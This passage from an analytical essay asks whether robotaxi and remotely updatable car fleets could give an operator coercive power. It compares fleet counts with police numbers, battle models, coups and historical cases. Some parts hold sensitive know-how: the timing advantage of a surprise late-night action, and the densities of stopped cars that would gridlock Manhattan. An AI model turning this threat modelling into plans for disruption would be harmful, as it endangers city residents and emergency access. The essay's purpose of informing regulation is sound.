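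The United States has 386 registered vehicles per police officer. Counting them all as remotely controllable would give a ratio over 140 times the one based on Tesla's recall. The United Kingdom has about 250 licensed vehicles per police officer and Japan has more than 300, but neither country publishes how many are updatable.

Amazon has a million warehouse robots worldwide, a third more than the number of sworn officers in the United States, but these robots have little effect on the public. Humanoid robots are still scarce. If every one shipped in 2025 had gone to the United States, there would be 58 police officers for each robot. A ratio for delivery drones cannot be calculated without a count of the aircraft.

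### San Francisco

National ratios don't show where robotaxis are common. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026), citing a Bloomberg breakdown, reports that Waymo had more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco region in September 2026. The San Francisco Police Department reported 1,535 full-duty officers early that year in a budget presentation to its oversight commission (SFPD, 2026). These figures give about 1.3 city police officers for each Waymo car in the region.

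The police number is low partly because the department is short of staff. It had 1,869 full-duty officers in 2019. In 2026 it had 1,608 officers, including those on short-term leave, which was about 650 fewer than recommended.

But the two counts cover different places. Waymo's service area around San Francisco exceeds 330 square miles, while the city covers 47. South of the city, the cars also serve San José and towns along the peninsula, which have their own police. Dividing the whole fleet by one city's force therefore greatly overstates the number of cars per officer.

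*CA Criminal Justice Personnel Data*, from PORAC, an association of Californian police officers, gives the number of sworn officers in each county in 2022. San Francisco had 2,692, San Mateo 990 and Santa Clara 3,082. Together they had 6,764, or 5.6 officers per car, which is more than four times the ratio for the city's police department alone. San Francisco County's total is well above the department's because it includes other agencies and officers who were not on full duty. Across California, city police make up about 48 per cent of sworn officers, sheriffs' deputies 39 per cent and the state Highway Patrol 9 per cent, according to the Public Policy Institute of California (PPIC).

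The three-county figure is somewhat too high, because Waymo does not serve all of those counties and some sheriffs' deputies work in jails. If two thirds of the officers worked in the towns that Waymo serves, the ratio would be 3.8 officers per car. A range of four to six is reasonable, still far below the national ratio of about 120.

California has more than 77,000 sworn officers, according to *Understanding Trends in Law Enforcement Staffing* (Martin, Premkumar and Acevedo, 2026). Herger's figures imply at least 2,100 Waymo cars in the state, so there are about 36 officers per car. Los Angeles County had 22,886 sworn officers in 2022, or about 25 for each of Waymo's 900 cars in Los Angeles. That ratio is between the state's and the Bay Area's.

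### Austin and Shenzhen

The city police are a better comparison for the fleet in Austin, where Waymo's service area is 150 square miles and the city covers about 320. Herger lists more than 300 Waymo cars there. The police department has roughly 1,500 officers, or about five for each car.

Austin has a second large fleet, however, whose cars drove slightly more miles there in one October week than Waymo's had averaged per week in the spring. If cars in both fleets drove the same average distance per week, the fleets were about the same size, and the city had about two and a half police officers per robotaxi. Including the sheriff's deputies and state troopers who also work in Austin would raise that number.

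No equivalent calculation is possible for Shenzhen, a southern Chinese city where robotaxis carry passengers. The staffing section of the Shenzhen Public Security Bureau's *2026年深圳市公安局（本级）部门预算*, the police headquarters' budget for 2026, lists 19 internal departments and six subordinate units but no headcount. At the national rate that UHRP cites, a city of 18 million people would have about 38,000 police, assistants and other security staff. As a rough limit, if Pony.ai moved every robotaxi it owns to Shenzhen, the city would still have about 14 of these staff for each car.

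### Who is on duty, and which cars are on the road

Police work in shifts, so only a fraction of a force is on duty at any moment. An officer who works 40 hours a week for 44 weeks a year, allowing for holidays, training and short illnesses, works 1,760 of the year's 8,760 hours, or 20 per cent. On average, about one officer in five is on duty, however the force arranges its shifts.

According to the Home Office, 4.6 per cent of police officers in England and Wales were on long-term absence in March 2026. That leaves about 139,000, of whom roughly 28,000 would be at work at an average moment, though not all of them on the street. The Home Office says that 90.5 per cent of officers have frontline roles, but that percentage excludes trainees in classrooms and people on long leave, among others. Frontline officers make up 79 per cent of all officers, which would put about 23,000 of them on duty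 across the two countries at an average moment.

By the same method, San Francisco would have about 310 police officers on duty, including some detectives and managers. Citizen Portal's *SFPD outlines hiring and process changes as department seeks to rebuild staffing* (2024), a machine-made summary of a public hearing, gives about 769 officers on patrol duty at the ten district stations. If one fifth of them are on duty at once, that is about 150, or 15 per district. The real number varies through the day because the department plans its patrol cars around the volume of calls from the public (SFPD, 2025). The department also relies on overtime, which raises the share on duty a little.

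Robotaxis are in use for more hours a day than police officers are on duty. Herger reports 1.4 million rides a month in the Bay Area, or about 39 per car per day. If each ride takes 20 to 25 minutes, including the drive to the passenger, a car is busy for 13 to 16 hours a day. Mileage gives a similar estimate, since Waymo's cars average about 1,000 miles a week, or 143 a day, which would take 13 hours at 11 miles per hour. So on average, about 60 per cent of the fleet is probably on the road at any given time. The rest are charging, under repair or waiting for customers.

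The correction therefore triples the ratio of robotaxis to police. In the United States as a whole, the figure falls from about 120 police officers per robotaxi to about 40 officers on duty per robotaxi on the road. In the Bay Area, the number of officers on duty is close to the number of robotaxis on the road.

| San Francisco Bay Area | Total | At an average moment | After a day's preparation |
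|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo cars | 1,200 | 720 | 1,080 |
| San Francisco police officers | 1,535 | 310 | 770 |
| Sworn officers in three counties | 6,764 | 1,350 | 3,400 |
| County officers per car | 5.6 | 1.9 | 3.1 |

The last column assumes that police chiefs cancel leave and put everyone on 12-hour shifts, which would keep half the officers on duty at any time. It also assumes that Waymo keeps 90 per cent of its cars on the road. With a day to prepare, the police would gain more than the fleet, and they could also bring in officers from other counties and the Highway Patrol. A company acting without warning would have its best ratio of cars to officers in the first hours. A late-night start might suit it especially well, because demand for rides is low, many cars are idle, and fewer police are on duty.

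Waymo would need about 2,250 cars in the Bay Area, less than twice its present fleet there, to have as many on the road as there are police officers on duty in the three counties. If the company reached 20,000 cars and kept the same share of them in the region, it would have about 6,300 there. Nationally, matching the number of officers on duty would take about 250,000 robotaxis, or 40 times the current number.

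Most privately owned cars are parked about 95 per cent of the time. Of the two million Teslas in the American recall, perhaps 80,000 to 100,000 are moving at an average moment, fewer than the roughly 150,000 police officers on duty. How much Tesla's large advantage in total numbers matters therefore depends on what the company could do with a parked car. Preventing the car from starting would be enough to strand its owner, but to block a road with it, the company would need the car to drive there by itself.

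### Private security guards

Private security guards, like police officers, are employed to control who goes where. The United States has about 1.2 million of them, or 1.6 for every police officer. Japan has about 585,000, more than twice its number of police officers. In the United Kingdom, around 450,000 people are licensed for security work, although not all of them do it. The Guardian reported in 2017 that private guards outnumbered police in more than 40 countries, and that India had about 7 million guards.

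Security guards can refuse people entry and sometimes detain them, and some carry guns. They outnumber American robotaxis by about 190 to one. Their largest employer, Allied Universal, has about 800,000 employees worldwide, slightly more than the number of sworn officers in the United States. Few people see the company as a rival to the police, however.

Adding guards to the police would raise the American ratio from 120 people per robotaxi to about 315. Whether to add them depends on the scenario. Guards at a hospital or power station would probably try to clear its gates if robotaxis blocked them. But guards work for whoever pays them, so a fleet operator could hire some to protect its depots.

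### The state's own drones and robots

Comparing machines with people also leaves out the machines that governments own. Police forces increasingly send a drone to an emergency before an officer arrives. The City of Oklahoma City reports that its police drone programme made 86 flights in its first two months, 56 to support officers and 30 to help with fires. That is fewer than two flights a day, so a single drone could have made them all.

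National inventories of police drones and robots are hard to find. Researchers at Bard College in New York counted 1,578 American police, fire and emergency agencies with drones in 2020. If each had two, they would have had about 3,200 drones, half as many as the country's robotaxis in late 2026. Police also have ground robots, mostly for handling bombs. In 2016, police in Dallas attached explosives to one and used it to kill a gunman.

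Armies have far more drones. In late 2025 the US Army was buying about 50,000 a year, roughly eight times the number of American robotaxis. It announced then that it wanted at least a million within two to three years. Many of the drones it buys are small and meant to be used up in combat or training, so it has fewer ready to fly than it has bought. Unlike delivery drones, some are built to carry weapons.

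## Fleet size as the measure

The argument from numbers usually has three premises: machines outnumber, or soon will outnumber, the people who could restrain them; whoever commands the machines can direct many of them to one purpose; and the larger side tends to win a contest of force. The conclusion is that a company with a big enough fleet would have the potential to coerce others, and that an observer could track this potential by counting vehicles.

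The ratios above weaken this argument, since in the United States only remotely updatable cars outnumber the police. How many machines one party can command depends on central software control. Researchers have studied the remaining idea, that more units bring more power to coerce, in armies and police forces for over a century.

### RAND's comparison

Vermeer and colleagues begin *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* with such a comparison. They warn that robots will outnumber American officials, and support this by claiming that the world's robots and its users of AI tools both far outnumber the federal workforce. Their chart compares combined worldwide figures for the mobile robot market, autonomous vehicle sales and drone sales with the numbers of American federal civilian employees, active-duty troops and reserves.

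The chart compares worldwide machine sales with a human total from a single country's federal government. Sales are an uncertain guide to the number of working machines. The human total includes tax clerks and park rangers but omits state and local police, who would be the first to respond to a street full of hijacked cars. That total is between four and five million, so adding the country's 752,000 police officers would raise it by roughly a sixth.

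A comparison limited to American machines can give the opposite result. Even if all of Amazon's million warehouse robots were in the United States, those robots, the robotaxis and Serve's delivery robots would together number about a quarter of the federal workforce. American machines outnumber that workforce only if the count includes hobby drones, household robots or private cars. But Vermeer and colleagues are writing partly about the future, and robots may well outnumber American officials before long. One forecast they cite has worldwide shipments of mobile robots reaching 2.8 million by 2030.

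The comparison makes more sense as a statement about workload. Vermeer and colleagues expect the large number of robots to make audits and inspections difficult. However, an inspector who checks a fleet's driving software has checked it for every car that runs the same version. Waymo recalled 3,791 driving systems in May with a single filing. The workload probably depends more on the number of designs and operators than on the number of machines.

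The chart also fits a hijacker better than a fleet operator, because a hijacker could use any machines that share a weakness, whoever owns them, while an operator commands only its own. The example policies that Vermeer and colleagues list restrict what robots can do or who can reach their software, but not how many robots a company may run. They include limits on speed and torque, and a rule that robots may receive software updates only through a cable at an authorised charging station.

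### Headcounts in political science

Political scientists use headcounts to compare states. In *Coercive Capacity and the Prospects for Democratization* (2012), Michael Albertus and Victor Menaldo measured coercive capacity by the size of the armed forces relative to the population. They argue that this capacity hinders democratisation because a regime can use it to repress its opponents. This is plausible, since a larger force can watch more streets, guard more buildings and hold more prisoners.

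Hanson and Sigman's *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions* (2021) estimates state capacity from 1960 to 2015 using 21 indicators, including military personnel and police officers per 1,000 inhabitants. Both of these enter the model as logarithms, so each doubling counts equally. On that scale, Waymo's growth from about 1,000 cars to 4,488 would count about as much as its planned growth from 4,488 to 20,000. Researchers often use logarithms simply to stop a few extreme countries from dominating the results, so the choice does not prove that each extra soldier matters less than the last.

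Hanson and Sigman caution that the size of a force is an imperfect measure of coercive capacity. Some countries keep order with little or no army, such as Costa Rica, which abolished its army in 1948. A large army may also be a sign of war or insecurity, either of which can drain a state. Hanson and Sigman therefore add expert ratings, including how far the state holds a monopoly on force and how much of its territory it controls.

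Hendrix (2010), in *Measuring state capacity*, is more sceptical of military measures. He compared 15 ways of measuring state capacity in research on civil conflict and concluded that surveys of bureaucratic quality and measures of tax capacity were the best justified. Dragu and Gieczewski, in *Strength in Numbers?*, present a formal model of authoritarian regimes in which higher security spending can accompany a lower capacity for repression if corruption and other failures of control grow within the security services.

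Cars cannot be bribed, so a fleet should lose less of its strength to corruption. But headcounts may work as a measure of states partly because a government that can recruit, pay and supply a large army usually has a competent administration too. Similarly, a company that keeps 4,000 robotaxis in service must have depots, mechanics, remote staff and reliable software. A carmaker's sales total is much weaker evidence of such an organisation, because the owners do most of the upkeep.

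### Twenty per thousand

Military planners have tried to work out how many people it takes to control a population. In *Force Requirements in Stability Operations*, Quinlivan (1995) examined operations in which soldiers and police together restore and maintain order. He argued that the size of the force should depend on the number of inhabitants, not insurgents, because most of the force has to protect and control people where they live. The table compares his cases with some of the machines counted earlier.

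| People or machines | Per 1,000 inhabitants |
|---|---|
| US Constabulary in occupied Germany, after 1945 | 2.2 |
| United Nations force in Cambodia, early 1990s | 2.2 |
| Indian security forces in Punjab, early 1990s | 5.7 |
| US troops in the Dominican Republic, 1965 | 6.6 |
| British and local forces in Malaya, 1952 | About 20 |
| British forces and police in Northern Ireland | About 20 |
| Robotaxis in the United States, 2026 | 0.02 |
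| Waymo cars in three Bay Area counties, 2026 | 0.3 |
| Teslas in the US software recall, 2023 | About 6 |

Quinlivan called his cases suggestive in that article and did not turn 20 security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants into a rule. But in a later article, which OxBlog (2003) quotes, he wrote that successful strategies for controlling populations had required at least that ratio, about ten times the ratio for policing a tranquil population. The US Army and Marine Corps cited 20 per 1,000 as a minimum in their 2006 counterinsurgency manual.

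By that standard, controlling the United States would take about 6.8 million robotaxis, even if each were as useful as a soldier. The three Bay Area counties would need about 70,000, nearly 60 times Waymo's fleet there. There are, however, about as many Teslas per resident as there were Indian forces in Punjab, which critics accused of hundreds of disappearances and summary executions during a counterinsurgency campaign. Tesla could not carry out such a campaign by updating its cars' software. The ratio leaves out how much each unit can do, which matters far more when comparing cars with soldiers than when comparing soldiers with each other.

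Even human forces of the same size relative to the population can differ greatly in what they can achieve. The Constabulary in Germany and the UN force in Cambodia each had 2.2 people per 1,000 inhabitants. Quinlivan judged the Constabulary entirely adequate for its limited police duties. The UN force had no presence outside the large towns and no plausible ability to coerce the armed factions. The Germans had just surrendered, while the Cambodian factions still had armies. Quinlivan thought a force needed enough people to succeed, but that having them did not guarantee success.

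The Dupuy Institute, an American organisation that studies historical combat, points out that his conclusions rested on only 13 cases. Jeffrey Friedman (2011) tested them in *Manpower and Counterinsurgency*, using data from 171 campaigns since the First World War. He found that the number of troops per inhabitant in the area of operations was associated with success, but less strongly than theorists had assumed, and that there was no reliable threshold at 20 per 1,000 or anywhere else.

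Analysts disagree about how much troop numbers matter. One statistical analysis for the American military supported a minimum of 20 per 1,000 inhabitants and suggested that high confidence of success might require 40 to 50. The Dupuy Institute summarises several studies from the 2000s that used different methods and all found some relationship between manpower and results. Governments also tend to send more troops to harder wars, which would make numbers look less useful than they are. The evidence fits a gradual advantage from numbers better than a sudden change at one ratio, so a regulator should not expect to find a specific number of robotaxis per inhabitant above which a city becomes unsafe.

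### Lanchester's laws

*Aircraft in Warfare* (1916), by the British car engineer Frederick Lanchester, gives equations for how numbers and effect per unit combine when two forces wear each other down. In this case, a police officer would put a car out of action by having it towed or disabled, and a car would put an officer out of action by injuring or trapping the officer. Let *A* be the number of cars and *B* the number of officers, and let *a* and *b* be the effect of one car and one officer.

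The linear law applies when units meet one against one, or fire blindly into an area. Each side then loses units at a rate proportional to the product of the two sides' numbers, with cars lost at *bAB* and officers at *aAB*. Dividing one rate by the other shows that *aA* − *bB* stays constant throughout the fight. The sides are evenly matched when *aA* = *bB*, so a force's strength is its number of units multiplied by the effect of each, and doubling the number of cars doubles the fleet's strength.

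The square law applies when every unit can attack any opponent and several can attack the same one. The cars' loss rate, *bB*, then depends only on the number of officers, and the officers' loss rate, *aA*, depends only on the number of cars. The quantity *aA*² − *bB*² stays constant, and the sides are evenly matched when *aA*² = *bB*². Doubling the number of cars makes the fleet four times as strong, because there are twice as many attackers and the officers' attacks are spread over twice as many targets.

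The table shows how many cars it would take to match 300 officers, roughly the number on duty in San Francisco at an average moment. It sets an officer's effect at 1.

| Effect of one car | Cars needed under the linear law | Cars needed under the square law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 300 |
| 1/4 | 1,200 | 600 |
| 1/16 | 4,800 | 1,200 |
| 1/100 | 30,000 | 3,000 |
| 1/10,000 | 3,000,000 | 30,000 |
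| 0 | No number is enough | No number is enough |

Waymo's 1,200 cars in the Bay Area would match the 300 officers under the square law even if each car had only a sixteenth of an officer's effect. This is the best mathematical case for fleet size, since numbers can make up for much individual weakness. If each car had a hundredth of an officer's effect, the same fleet would lose, and about 275 of the officers would remain under the square law, or 288 under the linear law. As each car's effect approaches zero, the fleet needed to match the officers grows without limit.

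A side with fewer units also needs a much larger advantage per unit under the square law than under the linear law. If all 6,200 American robotaxis faced all 752,000 police officers, each robotaxi would have to be 121 times as effective as an officer to make the sides equal under the linear law, and nearly 15,000 times as effective under the square law.

Which law fits depends on the task. Obstruction is closer to the linear case, because cars blocking separate streets cannot support one another and tow trucks clear them one at a time. Surrounding a building is closer to the square case, but only a few dozen cars can reach the building at once. The effect per unit also depends on the task. An empty car may have almost no effect in detaining a person but a substantial effect in closing a tunnel, so no single value of *a* describes a fleet.

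Real battles follow these equations only loosely. J. H. Engel (1954) showed that the square law fitted American losses on Iwo Jima in 1945, but later researchers who studied Kursk and the Ardennes found no simple version that fitted well. The equations are still useful because they separate the number of units from the effect of each one. Anyone who infers coercive potential from fleet size alone has assumed a value for that effect, usually without stating it.

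### When the smaller side wins

The American military analyst Stephen Biddle criticised the emphasis on numbers in his book *Military Power* (2004). According to the Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016), he grouped theories of victory under three headings: numerical preponderance, superior technology and force employment, which is how an army uses what it has. Biddle found that standard measures of material strength, including the number of soldiers, predicted the winners of wars since 1900 little better than a coin toss. He argues that force employment matters as much as force size or technology, according to a review of the book, also called *Military Power* (2005).

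Biddle argues that modern firepower destroys troops who advance in the open, so a large army must disperse, use cover and coordinate its movements to survive long enough to benefit from its size. In Operation Goodwood in July 1944, for instance, three British armoured divisions attacked on a narrow front in Normandy after an enormous bombardment. They greatly outnumbered the German defenders but lost hundreds of tanks and did not break through. Numbers matter more when both sides are skilled.

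When people try to disable robotaxis, how quickly each side adapts may matter more than how many cars there are. Protesters in San Francisco showed this on a small scale in 2023, when they immobilised driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. One person with a stack of cones could stop a whole row of cars. A company could change its software to ignore cones, but protesters could then look for another method.

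Coups provide even more extreme examples. Davidson and colleagues, citing Erica De Bruin's *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), report that 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'Ba of Gabon, 60 deposed President Christophe Soglo of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and 10 carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Each group was tiny compared with the country's population and seized power because other armed units did not stop it in time.

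Davidson and colleagues describe the Gabonese coup as a success and date it to 1963, but it took place in February 1964, and French troops restored President M'Ba within about two days. The 150 soldiers were enough to capture him but not to hold out against the paratroopers France sent. So one of the three cases is partly evidence that numbers matter once someone intervenes.

The other two show that a small group can take over a state, not that a small force can control a population. The plotters in Dahomey and Ghana were soldiers, and once they had won, the rest of the army and the police began taking orders from them, so they had a large force to rule with. A fleet operator that surrounded a presidential palace with cars would not gain command of the army in the same way. These coups are good evidence against using the number of attackers to predict who will seize power, but weak evidence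 about how large a force it takes to rule.

### Private guards and the East India Company

Private security guards are perhaps the closest existing comparison to a large commercial fleet. They outnumber the police in many countries, and each guard is more effective than a robotaxi at most coercive tasks, yet they don't govern any of those countries. If numbers alone gave a company political power, the largest guard companies should already have it.

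Security guards are weak as a political force for several reasons unrelated to their numbers. They work at thousands of separate sites for clients with different interests. Most are unarmed and have little more legal authority than any other citizen. They would also have to agree to take part in anything unlawful, and a guard on a modest wage has little reason to risk prison for the company. A company would not have to persuade machines in the same way. The example shows that a company can employ a very large security workforce without coercing the public, but not that an equally large fleet under one command would be harmless.

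The English East India Company is a historical case on the other side. It began in 1600 as a private trading company and hired guards to protect its warehouses in India. In 1757 it defeated the ruler of Bengal at the Battle of Plassey with about 3,000 soldiers. By 1803 it had an army of around 200,000, roughly twice the size of Britain's own, according to the historian William Dalrymple in *The Anarchy* (2019). The company governed tens of millions of people, whom it taxed, judged and policed.

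The Company's history is weaker evidence that numbers bring power than the total size of its army suggests. At Plassey its force faced an army that contemporaries put at about 50,000, and it won largely because one of the enemy commanders, Mir Jafar, had agreed beforehand to hold back his troops. The Company's army grew most after the Company had gained power, so its size was at least as much a result of that power as a cause. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the Company the right to collect the revenue of Bengal and neighbouring provinces, and the taxes paid for more soldiers, who then conquered more territory.

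The Company also ruled with far fewer soldiers per inhabitant than Quinlivan's standard. If it controlled about 100 million people in the early nineteenth century, its 200,000 soldiers amounted to two for every 1,000 inhabitants. Local rulers, landlords and village watchmen did much of the daily work of keeping order. The army's size was of little use when its soldiers stopped obeying. In 1857 most of the Indian regiments in the Company's Bengal army mutinied or had to disband, and the British Crown took over the following year.

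The East India Company shows that a commercial force can become a coercive one. But its soldiers carried muskets and cannon from the start, its royal charter let it wage war, and it operated amid the collapse of the Mughal Empire. A robotaxi company has unarmed machines and a permit to carry passengers, and it operates within a strong state. A larger fleet would not directly change any of these differences. The Company's history is a reason to watch for the point at which a business gains public powers or public revenue, for example through a contract to transport prisoners or enforce road closures, as well as for growth in its fleet.

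### Size as a multiplier

Defenders of fleet size as a measure can accept most of this evidence and still argue that size multiplies the effect of a fleet's other attributes. In the simplest version of this argument, a fleet's coercive potential in a given task is the number of machines multiplied by the share in the right place, the share that would carry out the order, and the effect of each machine. Doubling the fleet then doubles its potential, unless one of the other factors is zero, in which case the potential is zero at any fleet size.

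Suppose an operator had 1,200 cars, half of them close enough to reach a city centre quickly and 90 per cent of those able to carry out an instruction. It could send 540. A carmaker with two million updatable cars, more than 1,600 times as many, could send only 200 if one in 10,000 were both nearby and capable of driving there unattended. But if a software update made one in 100 of its cars usable, it could send 20,000. A large fleet that is harmless because of some other limit becomes much more dangerous than a small one when that limit is removed.

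Fleet size can also matter through a threshold, though Friedman found none in counterinsurgency. Suppose a city's tow trucks can remove 100 stopped cars an hour. They would clear 50 cars in half an hour and 1,200 in 12 hours. The consequences may not grow as steadily as the delay, because a hospital can cope without deliveries or a change of staff for half an hour but perhaps not for 12 hours. The threshold depends on the city's tow trucks and reserves as much as on the fleet, and the city could raise it by buying more trucks.

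Fleet size usually changes slowly, which makes it a practical measure for an observer. Even an expansion much faster than Waymo's recent one would require factories, depots and charging points, so a regulator would have months of warning. The exception is a software update that lets privately owned cars drive themselves, which could add hundreds of thousands of autonomous cars in a few days.

### Limits on fleet numbers

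Several regulators have limited the number of autonomous machines, though for other reasons. In 2017 San Francisco limited testing of delivery robots to three per company and nine in the whole city, because officials worried about pedestrians on crowded pavements. In August 2023 California's Department of Motor Vehicles asked Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, to halve its San Francisco fleet while it investigated recent collisions. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night.

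American federal law has long let carmakers apply for an exemption to sell up to 2,500 vehicles a year that do not meet every safety standard, such as cars without steering wheels. The cap limits how many people are exposed to an unproven design. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill to raise the cap to 100,000, but it did not become law.

Under a drone rule proposed in 2025, the Federal Aviation Administration would supervise companies with larger fleets more closely. A delivery company could operate up to 100 active drones under a simple permit. A company with more would need a certificate, which involves stricter checks on how it manages safety. The agency reasons that larger operations carry more risk.

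City governments have also limited the number of cars with human drivers. New York has capped its yellow taxis since 1937, and in 2018 it stopped issuing most new licences for ride-hailing cars to reduce congestion and protect drivers' pay. Officials there know how to count vehicles and enforce a cap, so a limit on robotaxis would not require new institutions.

None of these limits was designed to prevent coercion, and a cap that did would be hard to set. A national cap well below Pony.ai's cash break-even point of at least 40,000 robotaxis could put the company out of business, while a cap above it would still let an operator put many thousands of cars in one city. Limiting each operator's share of a city's robotaxis would harm passengers less. Three companies with 1,000 cars each could provide as many rides as one company with 3,000, and none could send more than 1,000 cars anywhere. This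 would work only if the three companies did not all use the same supplier's driving software.

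## Geographic spread as the measure

A cap on each operator's share of a city's robotaxis would limit where a fleet is as well as how large it is. "Spread" can mean several things. Coverage is the number of cities or regions where an operator has machines. Density is the number of machines per square kilometre within them. Presence at critical sites means having machines near the few places whose obstruction would do the most harm, such as a hospital entrance, a bridge or a port.

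An operator that moved half its cars to a second city would double its coverage and halve its density in the first. If it moved 20 cars from the suburbs to the streets around a parliament, its coverage and average density would stay the same, but its coercive potential might change.

### Distance from base

The economist Kenneth Boulding gave the best-known account of why location matters to armed force. In *Conflict and Defense* (1962), he argued that a country can use less military power the farther it operates from its base. He called the rate of decline the loss-of-strength gradient.

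In the simplest version, strength falls in a straight line with distance. If two rivals have strengths *A* and *B* at home, are *D* kilometres apart and each lose *g* units of strength per kilometre, they are equally strong at *D*/2 + (*A* − *B*)/(2*g*) kilometres from the first rival's base. Suppose one country has a strength of 1,000, its rival 500 kilometres away has 600, and each loses one unit per kilometre. The stronger country would reach its rival's capital with only 500 and lose. The two are equally strong 450 kilometres from the stronger country's base, so the weaker country can hold everything within 50 kilometres of home. If better transport halved the loss per kilometre, the stronger country would reach the capital with 750 and win.

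Boulding thought forward bases could offset the gradient, and in 1964 he argued that cheaper transport, aircraft and missiles were making it less important. Kieran Webb replied in 2007 that distance still mattered, partly because air power had not replaced troops stationed near the fighting.

Distance might not weaken civilian fleets, because their machines are already in place. A robotaxi operator keeps cars all over a city every day, paid for by passengers' fares. It would not have to move anything into the city before acting, so nobody would see a build-up. Distance matters even less for carmakers, whose customers buy the cars, charge them and park them in nearly every town.

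But robotaxis have to return to a depot to charge, which would hinder a blockade of several days much more than one of a few hours. They also cannot operate outside the service area unless the operator extends the map. The United States has roughly 18,000 separate police agencies, so in most towns the police are as close as the cars. A fleet already in place therefore has an advantage over reinforcements from elsewhere, but not over the local police.

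### Where the machines are

Waymo had opened its service to the public in 14 cities by September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). The count depends on definitions. Herger refers to 13 metropolitan areas, lists 14, and adds that San José would make 15. The table uses the fleet sizes and service areas in Herger's list to calculate density.

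| Waymo region, September 2026 | Cars | Service area (km²) | Cars per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | Over 900 | Over 310 | 2.9 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | Over 1,200 | Over 855 | 1.4 |
| Austin | Over 300 | 390 | 0.8 |
| Atlanta | Over 200 | Over 260 | 0.8 |
| Miami | Over 200 | 260 | 0.8 |
| Dallas | 100 | 130 | 0.8 |
| Nashville | Over 100 | 155 | 0.6 |
| Phoenix | Over 500 | 905 | 0.6 |
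| Houston | Over 50 | 130 | 0.4 |
| Orlando | Over 50 | 155 | 0.3 |

San Antonio, Denver, San Diego and Tampa had dozens of cars each. Most of the figures are lower bounds, so the densities are approximate. Together, the service areas covered about 0.05 per cent of the country's land, and more than half the cars were in two regions of California.

Waymo had fewer cars in Los Angeles than in the Bay Area, but twice the density. If its cars were evenly distributed, a typical point in the Los Angeles service area would have about 36 within two kilometres, compared with 18 in the Bay Area and 7 in Phoenix. In practice, the cars cluster where people want rides.

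Density also changes the comparison with the police. Los Angeles County has about 25 sworn officers for each Waymo car, but those officers cover a county that includes mountains and desert. The city's police department has about 8,700 officers for some 1,215 square kilometres, or 1.4 per square kilometre with a fifth of them on duty. Waymo had 1.7 cars per square kilometre in its service area with 60 per cent of its fleet on the road. The police probably also concentrate on the busier districts that Waymo serves, so these figures don't prove that cars outnumber officers there, but they show that the two can be similar in number on the same streets despite the countywide ratio.

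These densities soon went out of date. In late October Waymo added nearly 250 square miles (about 650 square kilometres) of service area in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). If 50 of those square miles were in Los Angeles and Waymo added no cars there, density there would fall from 2.9 to 2.0 cars per square kilometre. Nationally, the fleet and the service area grew by similar proportions that autumn, so average density stayed at about 0.9.

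An operator can also serve a large area with few cars. Lambert notes that Tesla's Houston zone alone was about as large as Waymo's five additions combined, which makes it roughly five times the size of Waymo's Houston zone in September. A map of service areas would make Tesla look stronger in Houston, regardless of which company had more cars there.

Measuring spread in square miles also means counting every neighbourhood equally. The October expansion let riders in Nashville reach the zoo, and in San Diego it added University City, which lies beside a Marine Corps air station. Service to the zoo hardly matters to a study of coercion, while service near the air station might. The total area doesn't reflect that difference.

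Warehouse robots are much more concentrated than cars. Amazon has a million robots in just over 300 buildings, an average of about 3,000 per building, and no street fleet comes close to that density. Because the robots stay indoors, their density matters only to the people who work beside them.

Privately owned cars are nearly everywhere. The American recall covered about 6 Teslas per 1,000 inhabitants. At that rate, a rural county of 10,000 people with no robotaxis would have about 60 of these Teslas, and the three Bay Area counties would have about 21,000, more than 17 times Waymo's fleet there. Owners also drive their cars into places that robotaxis rarely enter, such as staff car parks, garages under office buildings and military bases. Private cars are more widespread than robotaxis in every sense, although few can go anywhere without a driver.

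### Stalled cars in Manhattan

Density would matter most if a small number of stopped cars could paralyse a city. In *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*, the physicists Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019) tried to calculate how many it would take. They assumed that many cars stopped at the same moment and studied the effect on surrounding traffic, not how someone might break into the cars.

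They simulated a three-lane road with standard equations for how drivers follow the car ahead and change lanes, then stopped randomly chosen vehicles and let the others try to get round them. The simulations ranged from nearly empty to packed roads, and from no stopped cars to all of them. Traffic stopped completely in about 85 per cent of the simulations and moved much more slowly in the rest.

Stopped cars blocked all traffic when they happened to line up across every lane with no gap wide enough to pass through. Physicists call this percolation, the point at which scattered pieces join into an unbroken chain. An ordinary jam instead builds up gradually behind an obstacle. The blockage depended on the number of stopped cars per kilometre of lane, and the amount of other traffic made little difference.

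For a two-lane road of length *L* with *ρ* stopped cars per kilometre in each lane, Vivek and colleagues' formula for the probability of a complete block is

*P* = 1 − [1 − (*s*/*L*)(2 − *s*/*L*)]^((*ρL*)²)

Here *s* is 14 metres, the minimum distance between two stopped cars in neighbouring lanes that lets a third car pass between them. The term (*s*/*L*)(2 − *s*/*L*) is the chance that one randomly placed pair is closer than *s*. The exponent is the number of such pairs, so doubling the number of stopped cars quadruples the number of pairs that could block the road. On a one-kilometre road, the formula gives a probability of a block of about 22 per cent for 3 stopped cars per kilometre of lane, about 60 per cent for 6 and 98 per cent for 12. Density therefore has a much sharper effect than in the simple multiplication of fleet size by other factors, where the effect is proportional.

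Vivek and colleagues then applied the formula to a map of Manhattan. They marked each street as open or blocked at random, with odds based on its length and number of lanes, and measured how many junctions drivers could still reach from one another. With fewer than about 10 stopped cars per kilometre of lane, only small areas were cut off, and people almost anywhere could still reach hospitals and fire stations. At about 13, the network broke into separate pieces of similar size. Above 20, almost every street was blocked.

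The breaking point of 13 is about 10 per cent of all the cars that Manhattan's streets can hold, or about 30 per cent of the vehicles on them in intermediate traffic. Georgia Tech's *Hackers Could Use Connected Cars to Gridlock Whole Cities* (2019), a summary of the version published in a physics journal, gives percentages of the cars on the road. Stopping 20 per cent of them at rush hour would freeze traffic completely, and stopping 10 per cent would keep emergency vehicles from getting through quickly.

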